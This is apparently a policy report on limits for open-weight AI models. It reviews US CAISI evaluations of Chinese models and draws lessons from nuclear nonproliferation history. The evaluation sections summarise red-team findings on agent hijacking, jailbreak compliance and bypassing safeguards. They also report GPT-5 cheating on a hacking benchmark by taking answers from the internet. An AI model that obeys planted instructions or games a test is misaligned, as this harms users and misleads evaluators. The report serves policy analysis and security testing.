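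If a model fails the test after release, the result can only affect the next release and warn defenders, so the original limit needs a margin. If better methods add about 4 points a year to a retrained model's score, and officials expect people to use the model for two years, the model should score at least 8 points below the danger line when its developer publishes it. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that yearly gain, but repeating OpenAI's test on gpt-oss each year with the same budget would provide one.

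Such a test would make one kind of American promise unusually easy to check. Suppose Washington promised that American companies would publish only models that stayed below an agreed line after retraining. Any government with enough chips and skilled staff could download the weights and repeat the test, without asking permission or admitting foreign inspectors. It would discover a violation only after publication, when harm was already possible. But because Washington would know that others could catch a violation, the promise would have some of the credibility that a company's private assurance lacks.

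## American government evaluations of Chinese open-weight models

If governments agreed on a limit for open weights, someone would still have to test each model and announce the result. CAISI, a US government body, already does this kind of testing and has published evaluations of at least eight Chinese open-weight models since September 2025. Its measurements of hacking ability have held up fairly well when others repeated them. Accepting its judgment of what is safe to publish would be a bigger step, because CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American AI, and it mostly measures how far Chinese models are behind.

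### CAISI's mandate

The 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI also assesses the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, how widely people use foreign ones, the state of international competition, and any security flaws or "malign foreign influence" that come with adversaries' models. NIST does not list deciding which models are safe to publish among these tasks. CAISI is the AI industry's main federal contact for testing, and NIST describes it as one of the ways it advances American leadership in AI.

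### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and some private ones that it had built with universities and other agencies. NIST reported these main results:

- The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks.
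- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini.
- Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker, which is called agent hijacking. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.
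- With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American ones.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The researchers described their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

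### Later evaluations

CAISI has published at least five more evaluations, one of them with Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Chinese model | Published | What the testers measured | Main capability result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Eight capability benchmarks, censorship in four languages, downloads | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Nine capability benchmarks, cost | About 8 months behind the American frontier |
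| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Nine capability benchmarks, agent hijacking, safeguards | Level with an American model 6 months older overall, and 4 months older in hacking |
| Kimi K3 (with Britain) | July 2026 | 41 hacking tasks and one simulated network | Well below the best American models |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Hacking ability | The strongest open-weight model for hacking so far |

To turn benchmark scores into a lag in months, CAISI borrows a method from school exams called item response theory. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, then finds the values that best fit the results, assuming that the chance of success is

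1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put that model at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times better odds, so on a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time. V4 Pro was closest in ability to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

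The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) based its estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on narrower evidence, a single benchmark called ExploitBench. Its 41 tasks ask a model to turn a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, into a working attack. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 tasks. In the simulated company network, it got to step 17 of 32, against 28.5 for the American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

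The British and American institutes published these results on July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights. In principle, this was early enough to influence the release, but neither government had authority over Moonshot, and the institutes did not say whether releasing the weights would be safe.

### Whether the comparisons are fair

NIST's summary of the 2025 results compared the best American model, which was closed, with DeepSeek's best, which was open. This is a reasonable measure of a national lead, but it is less useful to a government that wants to keep its own copy of a model's weights, because GPT-5's weights are not available to download.

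For that purpose gpt-oss is the better comparison, and both Chinese models outscored it on most benchmarks. In the figures that CAISI published with its Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation, DeepSeek V3.1 scored higher than gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks and Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher on seven. gpt-oss beat V3.1 only on the two hacking benchmarks.

The choice of American model also affects the cost comparison. In 2026 CAISI adopted a stated rule for choosing which models to compare with V4 Pro. It excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token (a small chunk of text), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. An agency interested only in advertising American products would probably not have published this result.

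A more serious complaint is that CAISI compares Chinese weights alone with American models protected by their developers' safeguards. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but used the American models through their developers' cloud services. For the safety tests, those services kept their extra filters on, while GLM-5.2 had only the refusals trained into its weights. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might have given different results.

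CAISI defends its testing on the grounds that anyone who hosts GLM-5.2 gets it without added filters. This is a good reason to use the test to measure the risks that come with the weights. But the test is not a fair way to judge whether Z.ai is more careless than OpenAI, because anyone who downloads gpt-oss also gets it without OpenAI's filters.

CAISI ran the capability tests with the American models' filters off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. Each test setup makes sense by itself, but together they show the American models at their most capable in one set of tests and at their safest in another, and an ordinary customer can't have both at once. A foreign security team comparing products would get the filtered version, which might refuse legitimate work, as Hugging Face found in July.

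CAISI and the Chinese developers also disagree about the size of the gap. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with models about eight months old. CAISI attributes the difference mainly to the choice of benchmarks, and says it committed to its own set before seeing any results. V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 on science and mathematics questions but fell far behind on abstract puzzles, hacking and PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language.

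The weighting also enlarges the gap. CAISI gives equal weight to five subject areas, and two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, had only one benchmark each in V4 Pro's results. GPT-5.5 leads by about 14 points in a plain average of all nine benchmarks and by 20 when the scores are averaged by subject first. CAISI had also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. The weighting is defensible, because three mathematics tests on which every leading model gets nearly full marks shouldn't count for three times as much as hacking. But another government could reasonably choose other weights and get a shorter lag. Epoch AI estimated that same month that open models in general lagged by four months.

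Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in the joint test, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The institutes did not name those American models, so once Kimi K3's weights came out, outsiders could rerun only its half of the comparison.

### Politics in the results

In the 2025 announcement, NIST listed security flaws and censorship together as possible risks to American national security, although censorship has no bearing on whether a model would help someone build a weapon. A government that disagreed with Washington about China might therefore dismiss the hijacking results as propaganda along with the censorship findings.

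It is still fair to test for censorship. A ministry planning a public chatbot would want to know about it, and the effect varies a lot by language. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* raises a similar concern, reporting that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the party's influence on what the models tell users.

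CAISI's political questions are flawed because they cover only Chinese positions. CAISI also put them to GPT-5, but they could not detect a model that repeated Washington's views. This limit comes from the Action Plan, whose mandate covers only the Communist Party. The evaluations of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contained no political tests, so the problem is now smaller in practice, though the mandate has not changed.

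American politicians have used both the weakness and the strength of Chinese models in CAISI's evaluations to argue for American AI. Lutnick argued in 2025 that DeepSeek's weakness made it unwise to rely on foreign AI. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited NIST's finding that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model for hacking, and argued that Chinese models were no longer safely behind. Their first group of recommendations is to build an American alternative. The two arguments are compatible because GLM-5.3 is much stronger than the models of 2025, but a foreign official might notice that every result seems to favour American suppliers. Lutnick's warning was also about "foreign" AI, which includes the models of any ally that Washington might ask to accept CAISI's evaluations.

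Advocates also repeat the figures long after CAISI measured them. In June 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that DeepSeek-based agents "are" 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions, although the number came from R1-0528, a year-old model. The following month CAISI reported that publicly available attacks had never hijacked GLM-5.2, and that the model withstood custom-made attacks better than other open models, though not as well as closed American ones. Chinese editors introduced a translation of the CNAS report, republished as 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), by telling readers that such threat claims serve to lobby the American government to suppress China. They were not writing about CAISI, but a Chinese official could easily make the same accusation against it.

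CAISI has also published findings that are embarrassing for American developers. It searched its records for cheating on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a task with an answer from the internet, and none for DeepSeek's models. Even if all three had counted towards GPT-5's score of 73.5%, they would explain at most 7.5 points of its 33.5-point lead over DeepSeek's V3.1.

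### What outsiders have reproduced

The best outside check comes from Japan's AI Safety Institute, which ran ExploitBench on some of the same models. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports the institute's results and quotes CAISI's and Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3. The table shows all these figures converted to percentages.

| Model | CAISI | Japan's institute | Developer |
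|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 21% | None given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 33% | None given |
| GLM-5.3 | 61%, best of three tries | 52%, one try | 54% |

The two governments' results for GLM-5.2 are close, and taking the best of three tries probably explains much of the difference on GLM-5.3. Small differences are normal even within one institute. For example, CAISI's joint report with Britain gives GLM-5.2 a slightly different score, 24%.

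Japan's institute, however, nearly reached a badly wrong result. Its first run scored GLM-5.3 at 4%, below the older GLM-5.2. The testers suspected a fault and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted code for grading. After they changed three settings that control how the model's earlier reasoning is passed back to it, the score rose to 52%. If an official had used the first score to decide whether the weights could be released, the strongest open-weight model for hacking at the time would have passed easily. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major release, which would leave little time to catch a mistake like this.

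Other testers' results support CAISI's broader findings on hacking. On short hacking tasks, Britain's institute separately matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, the same American model that CAISI had picked. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular also found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest openly available model it had tested. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once but trailed the leading models.

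Outside evidence on safeguards supports CAISI's findings, but less directly. *Security Stress Test*, by the nonprofit FAR.AI, found that a single fixed string of text could get past V4 Pro's refusals on many different requests. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, bypassed that model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. Neither result reproduces the 94% or the 12-fold figure of 2025, which concerned older models. Outsiders also cannot rerun CAISI's private tests, including PortBench and its current hijacking test, so other governments have to take those scores on trust.

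Most of this evidence is about what models can do, which is not enough to decide whether to release them. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI left the model's built-in refusals in place and tried to get around them only with prompts, so it calls the results a lower bound on misuse. It did not retrain the model for harmful uses, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or compare the results with a danger threshold. Another government could accept all the results and still not know whether the US government thought Z.ai should have released the model.

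### American open-weight models

These evaluations cover American open-weight models much less. gpt-oss was a comparison model in 2025, and the main results for V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in 2026 compare those models with closed American ones.

CAISI's mandate explains most of this, because the Action Plan tells it to publish evaluations of Chinese models in particular. CAISI tests unreleased American models by agreement with their developers, which may limit what it can say about them. Those agreements can't explain the treatment of open models, since CAISI could download Amazon's Ergo as easily as it downloaded GLM-5.2. A better excuse, which the evidence supports, is that the strongest open models have mostly been Chinese and so deserve the most urgent attention. That excuse would weaken if American open models caught up, and the federal review would not cover them because of the August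 exemption.

CAISI could fully evaluate an American open model such as Ergo, with the same hijacking, jailbreak and biology tests it gave GLM-5.2, at little cost and without anyone's permission. That would improve its reputation abroad more than another report on DeepSeek would. If Ergo did badly and CAISI published the result anyway, other governments would have good reason to trust its next verdict on a Chinese model.

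### Chinese testing

The Chinese government has its own tests and would face the same suspicion. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities had begun building a safety benchmark for AI models, covering problems such as data leaks and false answers. China's internet regulator was already reviewing public AI models.

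Chinese testing also includes political content. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) describes C-Eval, a Chinese benchmark that includes multiple-choice questions on Marxism, Mao Zedong Thought and a compulsory university course in ideology. A model gains marks on C-Eval for knowing the party's doctrine, whereas CAISI counts agreement with the party's talking points against it, so the same training could improve a model's result on one evaluation and worsen it on the other. Hacking results are easier to agree on because the code either takes over the test system or doesn't, and Japan's institute could check this without taking a position on the Communist Party.

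## Double standards in nuclear nonproliferation and what they did to the bargain

A government can win agreement to rules that it does not follow itself. Five states have kept nuclear weapons for more than half a century under a treaty in which all the other members renounce them. In the 1970s the United States put off commercial plutonium reprocessing at home, partly to persuade other countries to do without it, but its closest allies continued. Both cases bear on whether Washington could ask other countries to withhold model weights while American companies publish theirs.

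### What the NPT exchanges

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons but promise not to give them to anyone else. The other members, now more than 180, promise never to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

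Members that renounce nuclear weapons get two things in return. Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Every member, including the five nuclear-weapon states, promises in Article VI to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

The non-nuclear states' promise to forgo nuclear weapons applies from the first day and inspectors check it, whereas Article VI sets no date for disarmament and no measure of progress. The treaty was originally due to last 25 years, so the non-nuclear states had some leverage because they could threaten to let it lapse. They gave that up in 1995 by agreeing to extend it indefinitely.

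### "Nuclear apartheid"

India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1998 it tested five nuclear devices, and a few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the tests in an American journal article, *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998). He complained that the nuclear powers "preach to the have-nots to have even less", and asked why deterrence would not work for India if it works for Western countries. He thought the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 had made the inequality permanent. By his account, India could have kept a nuclear option without openly building weapons if the world had not formally legitimised the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers.

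Singh's article also makes a more practical complaint, about security guarantees. China attacked India in 1962 and tested its first bomb in 1964. India sought a foreign guarantee of its security without success, and decided in 1968 not to sign the treaty. Singh wrote that nuclear powers were meanwhile protecting every region except Africa and southern Asia, including NATO's members, Japan, South Korea and Australia. He called these "differentiated standards of national security" a "nuclear apartheid". He objected to unequal protection as much as to unequal possession, and a fairer disarmament clause would have addressed only the second objection.

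Others doubted that unfairness explained the tests. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes them to a new consensus among Indian leaders that the country needed the weapons for its security, and to a strong public desire for international recognition. A critic in Himal Southasian's *India doomsday clock* argued that India was safer than it had been ten years earlier, and that the talk of fighting apartheid was a justification for joining the nuclear powers. A government that wants a weapon for other reasons has an incentive to blame a double standard. Removing the double standard would take away that excuse, but it might not change the government's decision.

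### The defence of unequal terms

Defenders of the NPT usually argue that it did not create the inequality, because the five nuclear powers already had their weapons. If the treaty had been delayed until they disarmed, many more countries would have armed first. Members without weapons also gain from each other's promises not to build them. Japan and South Korea are each safer if the other has no bomb, whatever weapons the United States keeps.

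Nuclear weapons have spread less than most people expected. Scheinman (2021) recalls predictions in the 1960s that 20 to 25 states could soon have them. Nine do today, and the number has hardly changed in 30 years, because South Africa gave up its weapons and North Korea built some. Scheinman lists several explanations from the research, including a widely shared norm, cooperation among the major powers, and American promises to defend allies. Of these, only the norm depends much on whether countries consider the treaty fair.

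H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review Forum 68* discusses a study by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that treats the nonproliferation treaty as collusion among the strongest states, which all wanted to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons. On that view, the treaty lasted because Washington and Moscow both backed it, and the closest AI equivalent would be an agreement that the United States and China both wanted to enforce.

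### The decision to defer reprocessing

Nuclear reactors produce plutonium, which stays in their spent fuel. A reprocessing plant separates it chemically. The plutonium can then be used as reactor fuel or in a bomb, as India's first nuclear test showed in 1974. At the time, the nuclear industry assumed that the United States and every other country with a large nuclear programme would eventually reprocess their fuel. American diplomats were meanwhile trying to stop other countries from buying reprocessing plants.

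Scowcroft, Cannon and Lynn, in *Nuclear Policy*, a secret memorandum of September 1976, gave President Ford four ways to deal with this.

| Option | Reprocessing in the United States | Policy abroad | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep encouraging it | Resist its spread, with no major new effort | Nobody |
| 2 | Encourage it and help pay for a demonstration | Tighten controls but accept that it will spread | The Commerce Department and two White House advisers |
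| 3 | Proceed only if its safety and benefits are clearly shown | Apply the same test and tighten controls | The State and Defense Departments and most other advisers |
| 4 | Renounce it | Urge everyone to renounce it | The arms control agency and two environmental bodies |

The memorandum contains the argument from example in almost the same words that people now use about AI. Options 3 and 4 might help persuade South Korea, Pakistan, Taiwan and Iran to do without reprocessing, because these countries could no longer say that Washington wanted to deprive them of benefits "that we were exploiting ourselves". But Scowcroft and colleagues warned that even complete renunciation was unlikely to stop richer countries such as France, West Germany and Britain.

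Ford chose the third option and announced it on October 28, days before he lost the election. In *Statement on Nuclear Policy*, Ford (1976) said the United States would no longer treat reprocessing as inevitable, and asked all countries to stop exporting reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years. In return, the United States would sign binding letters promising reactor fuel to countries that accepted "responsible restraints" on these technologies. This was an access bargain, with domestic restraint added to make it more persuasive. In a transcript at the Ford Library, a White House briefer called it the first presidential decision to align foreign and domestic policy on the subject.

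In April 1977, President Carter went further and deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely in his *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* (Carter, 1977). He refused federal money for a private plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, which had already cost its owners about $270 million. He also kept the ban on exporting reprocessing technology, promised to expand the supply of reactor fuel, and proposed an international study of the alternatives.

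Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, had seen the weakness in the plan a month earlier. *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981* (Martinez, 2002) quotes a memorandum in which Press asked, "If reprocessing proceeds abroad, what utility is there in the U.S. foregoing it?" Martinez thinks the administration never adequately answered him.

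The sacrifice was also smaller for the United States than for the countries it hoped would follow. Carter said in his statement that America had plenty of coal and could run its reactors without recycled plutonium. Japan had little fuel of its own. According to an American briefing paper at the National Security Archive, Japan depended on Middle Eastern oil states for 75% of its energy resources, and Washington had itself once urged the Japanese to build their reprocessing plant. Such a small sacrifice is a weak signal, and a government may well resent a request to make a much larger one.

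### How the allies responded

Japan's reprocessing plant at Tokai-mura was finished in 1977, just as Carter's policy took effect, and it needed American consent to reprocess fuel from the United States. Prime Minister Fukuda called the issue a matter of "life or death", according to Costello, who studied the declassified papers. *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility* (Smith, Holbrooke and Nye, 1977) reports that the American ambassador, Mike Mansfield, considered it the most critical issue between the two countries, and that Carter took it up personally. Mansfield urged a quick compromise. Carter let the plant run that year for the sake of relations with Tokyo, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (2003).

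Britain's state-owned British Nuclear Fuels wanted to build a plant at Windscale, in north-west England, that could reprocess 1,200 tons of fuel a year, much of it foreign. A judge held a 100-day public inquiry. According to his report, hosted by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the company argued that turning foreign customers away might add to proliferation because they might build their own plants. Ministers also had a commercial motive, according to Hansard, the record of Parliament. When the Commons debated the report in March 1978, Environment Secretary Peter Shore valued the Japanese contract alone at £200 million or more and said European contracts might be worth as much again. The IAEA reported that the government argued that reprocessing foreign fuel did not conflict with its nonproliferation policy. A substantial majority backed the plant, and in May Shore told the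 House that he had made the order allowing it (Shore 1978, *1978 Speech on Windscale*).

France expanded its reprocessing plant at La Hague and took in foreign spent fuel. West Germany sent spent fuel to France and Britain while planning a large commercial plant, which it abandoned in 1989, mainly because of cost and local opposition. Carter had never really asked these countries to stop. He said in 1977 that he was not trying to impose his will on Japan, France, Britain or West Germany, which already had reprocessing plants and special energy needs.

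Under American pressure, France and West Germany accepted a narrower restraint. They would stop spreading reprocessing technology to other countries but would not give it up themselves. France announced in December 1976 that it would sign no new contracts to export reprocessing plants, and West Germany did the same in June 1977, though it kept an existing deal with Brazil. In 1978 France also backed out of a contract to build a plant in Pakistan.

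Washington had more success with countries that depended on it for protection. In his statement, Ford welcomed decisions by South Korea and Taiwan to forgo reprocessing. Both had decided before he announced any restraint at home, so they cannot have been following an American example.

### The fuel-cycle evaluation

Carter's proposed study became the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation. Over two years, its eight working groups held 61 meetings with 519 experts from 46 countries, according to *INFCE and US non-proliferation policy* (1980). Japan and Britain chaired the reprocessing group, as Skjoldebrand records, and neither was likely to find against its own new plant. A British minister told Parliament that about 60 governments adopted the final reports in February 1980 (Hansard, 1980).

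American officials got part of what they wanted. The experts agreed that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors saved little or no money. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) summarised the advantage as "at best, small". The experts also agreed that countries could store spent fuel safely without reprocessing it, and that small developing countries had little need for the technology.

The Americans lost on the main question. NonPro Archive's *INFCE Status Report* (1979), an internal American assessment, criticized the study for making a strong economic case for breeder reactors, which run on plutonium, and for nearly treating all fuel cycles as equally risky. When countries disagreed, usually only a small minority sided with the United States.

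In *Nonproliferation Strategy for 1980 and Beyond* (1980), Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Gerard Smith, Carter's special representative on nonproliferation, told Carter how other countries saw the policy. Smith said American efforts had made other governments more aware of the danger, but that they saw the United States as an "unreliable supplier" and most believed its policy broke the promise of Article IV.

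Smith found almost universal objection to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, especially to its retroactive parts, which required the US government to renegotiate existing agreements and add new conditions. Japanese utilities, for instance, had signed reprocessing contracts in good faith and now had to ask Washington for permission case by case. Smith wrote that the uncertainty was pushing countries to build their own fuel plants, the opposite of what Congress wanted. He also wrote that the act had little if any effect on the countries that worried Washington most.

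Smith proposed to give allies with large nuclear programmes several years' permission to reprocess American fuel for breeder research. He knew this would look discriminatory, so he suggested sorting countries by their commitments and energy needs, and letting others join the favoured group when they met the same conditions. He still warned Carter not to underestimate how hard it would be to convince the countries left out.

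Carter's administration was also inconsistent about countries that had not renounced nuclear weapons. It cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme, then offered $400 million after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, a policy Martinez calls confused. In June 1980 it agreed to send India 38 tons of enriched uranium, although India refused inspections of all its sites. Martinez reports that Carter argued good relations with India mattered more than a fairly small amount of uranium. To a country that had accepted inspections, both decisions were evidence that the United States relaxed its rules for countries that had not.

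### Reagan's reversal

President Reagan lifted the ban on commercial reprocessing on October 8, 1981 (Reagan Library, 1981). A few weeks earlier, an American official had promised that Washington would stop trying to inhibit reprocessing in advanced countries that posed no proliferation risk, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. That same month, the administration loosened its controls on Japan's Tokai plant, over Senator John Glenn's objection to making "an exception for Japan" (National Security Archive, *US Japan negotiations over reprocessing plutonium use*, 2019).

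The United States set an example by forgoing commercial reprocessing, which lasted four and a half years as policy but much longer in practice. Clements wrote in *Tribute to Jimmy Carter* (2024) that the country had still not resumed it, mainly because the financial and technical obstacles were too great. Reagan wanted private companies to take the lead, but they saw no profit in it.

Opinions of Carter's policy also changed. *How Carter's nuclear policy backfired abroad*, written at the time, complained that America had lost its lead in breeder reactors and that other countries were turning elsewhere for fuel. Twenty years later, Keeny wrote in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)* that events had dramatically proved Carter right. Both have a point, because Carter was right about the economics but failed to persuade his allies. Von Hippel notes in *The Costs and Benefits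 of Reprocessing* that France and Japan each published studies showing that reprocessing cost more than storing spent fuel, and kept reprocessing anyway. When he wrote, the world had about 250 tons of separated civilian plutonium, enough for tens of thousands of weapons.

### The exemption for India

After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1992 they agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that put all their nuclear sites under inspection. India refused. President George W. Bush, who wanted India as a partner against a rising China, later negotiated an exception. The Suppliers Group approved it in September 2008, and Congress approved the American agreement a few weeks later.

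India promised to separate its civilian sites from its military ones, open 14 of its 22 reactors to inspection, and continue its voluntary halt to testing. It kept its weapons, stayed outside the NPT and remained free to make more plutonium for bombs. It had obtained most of what Article IV of the treaty offers without renouncing nuclear weapons, which every other buyer outside the five recognized nuclear-weapon states had done.

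Supporters replied that the deal put more Indian reactors under inspection, and that 34 years of isolation had not made India give up its weapons. But Pakistan asked for the same exception and did not get it. China sold Pakistan two more reactors anyway, claiming that an older contract covered them. From 2009 Pakistan also blocked talks on a treaty to end production of bomb material, arguing that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons. When India applied to join the Suppliers Group in 2016, China led the opposition.

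No member left the NPT in protest, so India's exemption did not wreck the treaty. One reason may be that India had waited 34 years for it. Suppose access is worth 10 units a year and the limits attached to it reduce that by 4. Over 50 years, a country that accepts the deal at once gains 300. A country that refuses and gets access without limits after 34 years gains only 160. It would gain 400 if the exemption came after 10 years, and the two choices would be equal if it came after 20. An exemption therefore does most harm to a bargain when other countries expect to get one soon. A country might not have to hold out for long in AI, where a few months count as a long lead.

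### Research on whether disarmament brings cooperation

American officials have often argued that reducing the US arsenal would win more support for nonproliferation. Jeffrey Knopf's "Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation" (*International Security*, 2012) examines this "linkage" claim and sorts the arguments on both sides by the kind of cause they rely on: security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. The sorting helps because each kind calls for different evidence. If the cause is domestic politics, for example, researchers should look for ministers who used American cuts to win an argument at home. If it is security, they should find that a country's behaviour depends on which nuclear powers threaten or protect it.

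A shorter version from the Belfer Center describes two replies to the linkage claim. Most critics say there is no link, because other things drive a country's nuclear decisions. They point out that the United States and Russia have cut their arsenals substantially without a noticeable rise in support for nonproliferation. Some critics predict that disarmament would make allies doubt American protection and build their own weapons.

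Knopf concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament would tend to increase support for nonproliferation, but that too many other factors affect governments' decisions for disarmament to solve the problem alone. Knopf based this conclusion on a judgment about which arguments are more convincing, not on a statistical test.

Matthew Kroenig tested part of this argument in the *Journal of Peace Research* in 2016. He compared the size of the American arsenal over time with whether other countries explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether they passed on sensitive nuclear technology, and how they voted on nonproliferation in the UN Security Council. He found no relationship between the arsenal's size and any of these.

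His result counts against a simple version of the linkage claim, but it isn't conclusive. In any given year, the size of the American arsenal is the same for every country in the study, so its effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed over the decades. The arsenal fell from more than 31,000 warheads in 1967 to about 5,000 in 2010, still far more than most countries would regard as disarmament. Nobody has observed what would happen if the United States came close to zero. The number of warheads is also a poor measure of the commitment Knopf was writing about.

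The evidence for security guarantees is stronger. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), introducing a set of studies on nuclear policy, report that Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found support for the idea that a nuclear guarantee reduces a country's incentive to build its own weapons. The treaty itself seems to matter too. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) found that NPT members were less likely to seek weapons, even after accounting for the fact that countries with no interest in weapons are the most willing to join.

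### What carries over to model weights

The NPT shows that countries will sign unequal terms, but its inequality is milder than the one American policy would create. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states may keep their weapons but promise not to give them to anyone, so all members accept much the same rule against spreading the technology. Publishing a model's weights gives the technology to everyone. If Washington asked other countries to withhold weights while American companies published equally capable ones, it would be like a nuclear power selling plutonium while asking other countries not to. A deal in which American companies used and sold access to their best models but kept the weights private would be much closer to the NPT.

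France and West Germany refused to give up reprocessing but agreed to stop exporting reprocessing plants. A request to withhold weights resembles that export restraint, because the company can still use its own model. But it would hurt some Chinese developers more than the export restraint hurt French engineering firms, because those developers rely heavily on open weights to win users abroad. The United States would again be setting an example that is easier for its own leading companies to follow than for the companies it wants to persuade.

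Smith's report to Carter also suggests that customers may forgive unequal terms more readily than changes to existing terms. Almost everywhere, he heard complaints about new conditions on old contracts. The sudden cut-off of Anthropic's models in June 2026 was a harsher change than anything in the 1978 act.

Building a reprocessing plant takes years and hundreds of millions of dollars, and inspectors can count the fuel that goes in. Plutonium separated in France does not add to Pakistan's supply, but once one company publishes a model's weights, every country can have them the same day. The NPT could therefore survive a few holdouts, whereas an agreement to withhold weights needs nearly all the capable developers. If six companies could publish a frontier model, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its promise not to for a year, the chance that all six keep it is only 53%.

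Like frontier AI models, the Barnwell reprocessing plant was privately owned, but it needed a federal licence and, in practice, federal money, so Carter could stop it by refusing to help. A company currently needs neither a federal licence nor federal money to publish weights.

The NPT recognised as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, a criterion that was easy to verify and impossible to meet later. AI has no comparable event to separate permitted leaders from other countries. A developer that was a year behind may catch up in one release, so any list of leaders would soon be out of date. This makes a permanent privilege for them harder to defend. It is also less necessary, since a limit based on what a model can do could apply to every country from the start.

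Much of the restraint that people credit to the NPT came from American protection. South Korea and Taiwan gave up reprocessing while the United States still planned to reprocess its own fuel, because they could not risk losing American support. India cited its lack of such protection as a reason for refusing to sign the treaty. Access to a better chatbot or coding agent is a much weaker inducement than a promise of military defense. The United States might persuade countries that already rely on its protection to withhold weights even if it doesn't withhold its own, but China, whose developers publish the strongest open models, does not rely on that protection.

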